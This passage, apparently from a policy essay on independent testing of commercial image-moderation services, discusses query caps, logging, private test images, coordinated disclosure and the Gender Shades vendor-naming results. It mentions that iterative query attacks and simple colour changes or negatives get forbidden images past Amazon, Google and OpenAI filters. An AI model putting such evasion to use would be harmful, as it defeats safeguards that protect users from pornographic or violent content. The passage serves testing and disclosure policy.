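A cap on calls limits costs and slows model copying, but it is a poor defence against attacks on single images. In the iterative attacks by Li and colleagues, every successful image took fewer than 3,000 queries, and more than half took 1,000 or fewer. The team ran all its experiments within providers' free allowances. It concluded that a high cap would not work and noted that many legitimate websites also make many calls in a short time.

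A low cap on API calls would hurt honest testers more than attackers. Amazon's free allowance at the time was 5,000 calls a month, which would have covered attack searches by repeated queries on several pictures, and an attacker may need only one to succeed. A tester who sent 76 versions of each photograph could cover only 65 photographs with the same allowance, and a measured failure rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A testing service could instead set a low cap for new clients and raise it once someone has reviewed their test plan.

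#### Logs

Logs let a testing service investigate complaints. They should record the client, the target, the settings, the time and reply for each call, and a fingerprint of each image. In these records, a client who keeps altering one forbidden picture until it gets through, then stops, would look different from one who completes a test of 1,000 pictures. The logs could also help settle disputes such as the one over the MIT study, whose results Amazon said it could not reproduce.

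The logs create risks, because a complete record of a moderation test is a collection of pornography or violence. Chen, Carlini and Wagner store encoded images rather than the originals partly to protect privacy, and a testing service could do the same. A provider might also go to court to find out who commissioned a critical test. Deleting names from the logs after a fixed period would protect clients but leave less time to discover misuse.

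#### Private test images

A testing service has two good reasons to keep its altered images private. An image that gets past one filter may also get past others, so publishing successful images gives attackers something they can use immediately. Publication also lets a provider train its model on those images, which would make them unreliable for later tests.

If the tester withholds the images, nobody else can check the work, which is a serious drawback when the tester competes with the provider. Secrecy could also conflict with the publication rule in the AWS and Google Cloud contracts. One solution is to give the images in confidence to the provider and an independent laboratory, and publish the failure rates, the number of images and a general description of the method. The laboratory could then confirm the result without releasing the images, though it is unclear whether this arrangement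 would satisfy the contracts.

### Telling the provider before the public

In coordinated disclosure, a tester reports a flaw to the provider privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Software security researchers often allow about 90 days. The provider can correct mistakes and ask for a delay, but it can't stop publication, so the tester stays independent.

The procedure needs some changes for image services. A programmer can often remove an ordinary software flaw completely, but a provider that retrains its moderation filter may only reduce a failure rate from 40% to 10%. Because the flaw may never disappear, the tester should set a publication date at the start instead of waiting for a complete fix.

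The same flaw may also affect many companies. Alecci and colleagues found that simple colour changes got some images past systems from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. A tester who warned only one of them would leave the others exposed when the results were published. The tester may not know which smaller firms use the same model or have the same weakness.

Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier proposed a safe harbour for AI research, make three proposals for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would use a standard report form, and providers would set up disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs. Shared infrastructure would pass each report on to everyone affected, since one flaw can appear in several companies' products.

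A useful report of a flaw in an image service would give the failure rate, the counts behind it, the model version and the steps needed to repeat the test, and would explain who might be harmed. Any model makes mistakes, so a provider can learn almost nothing from a single misread photograph. Its engineers need the failure rate and the counts to decide whether to act.

Shared reporting has its own risks. The more companies receive the details of an attack before anyone has fixed the problem, the more likely those details are to leak. Some recipients will also be competitors, and one could use a report to embarrass a rival even though its own service has the same flaw. A coordinator could reduce this risk by telling each company only about its own results until the publication date.

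The tester must also decide how much to publish. For a moderation filter, the failure rate and the study design are enough to warn customers, while the exact settings mainly help people who want to repeat the attack. Withholding the settings gives limited protection if the change is as obvious as a photographic negative. Withholding details is more useful when the attack relies on an efficient search method that few people could work out themselves.

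### Whether naming companies works

The best-known evidence on publicly naming vendors comes from facial analysis. In 2018, *Gender Shades* tested gender classification by services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese provider Face++ on images of 1,270 members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. Amazon objected to this second study, which came from MIT.

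| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had released new versions and substantially reduced their error rates. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, still had error rates close to the named companies' rates before publication. This suggests that being named pushed companies to improve. The original researchers had told the companies about their results before publication, so early notice did not prevent public pressure from working.

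However, the comparison is not an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs before, so their services may also have improved over the same period, from a worse starting point. The named companies might have improved anyway, since commercial services change often. They also knew which benchmark the researchers had used, so some of the gain may not extend to other photographs.

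The evidence that publishing flaws improves robustness is even weaker. After Hosseini and colleagues published their noise test of Google's Vision API in 2017, a 2019 study described the service as more robust, but there was no comparison with a provider that had not been criticized. A better study would test several services privately, publish the results for a randomly chosen half and retest all of them a year later with new images. The researchers would have to withhold the remaining results from customers for that year, which would be hard to justify if the test had found a dangerous flaw.
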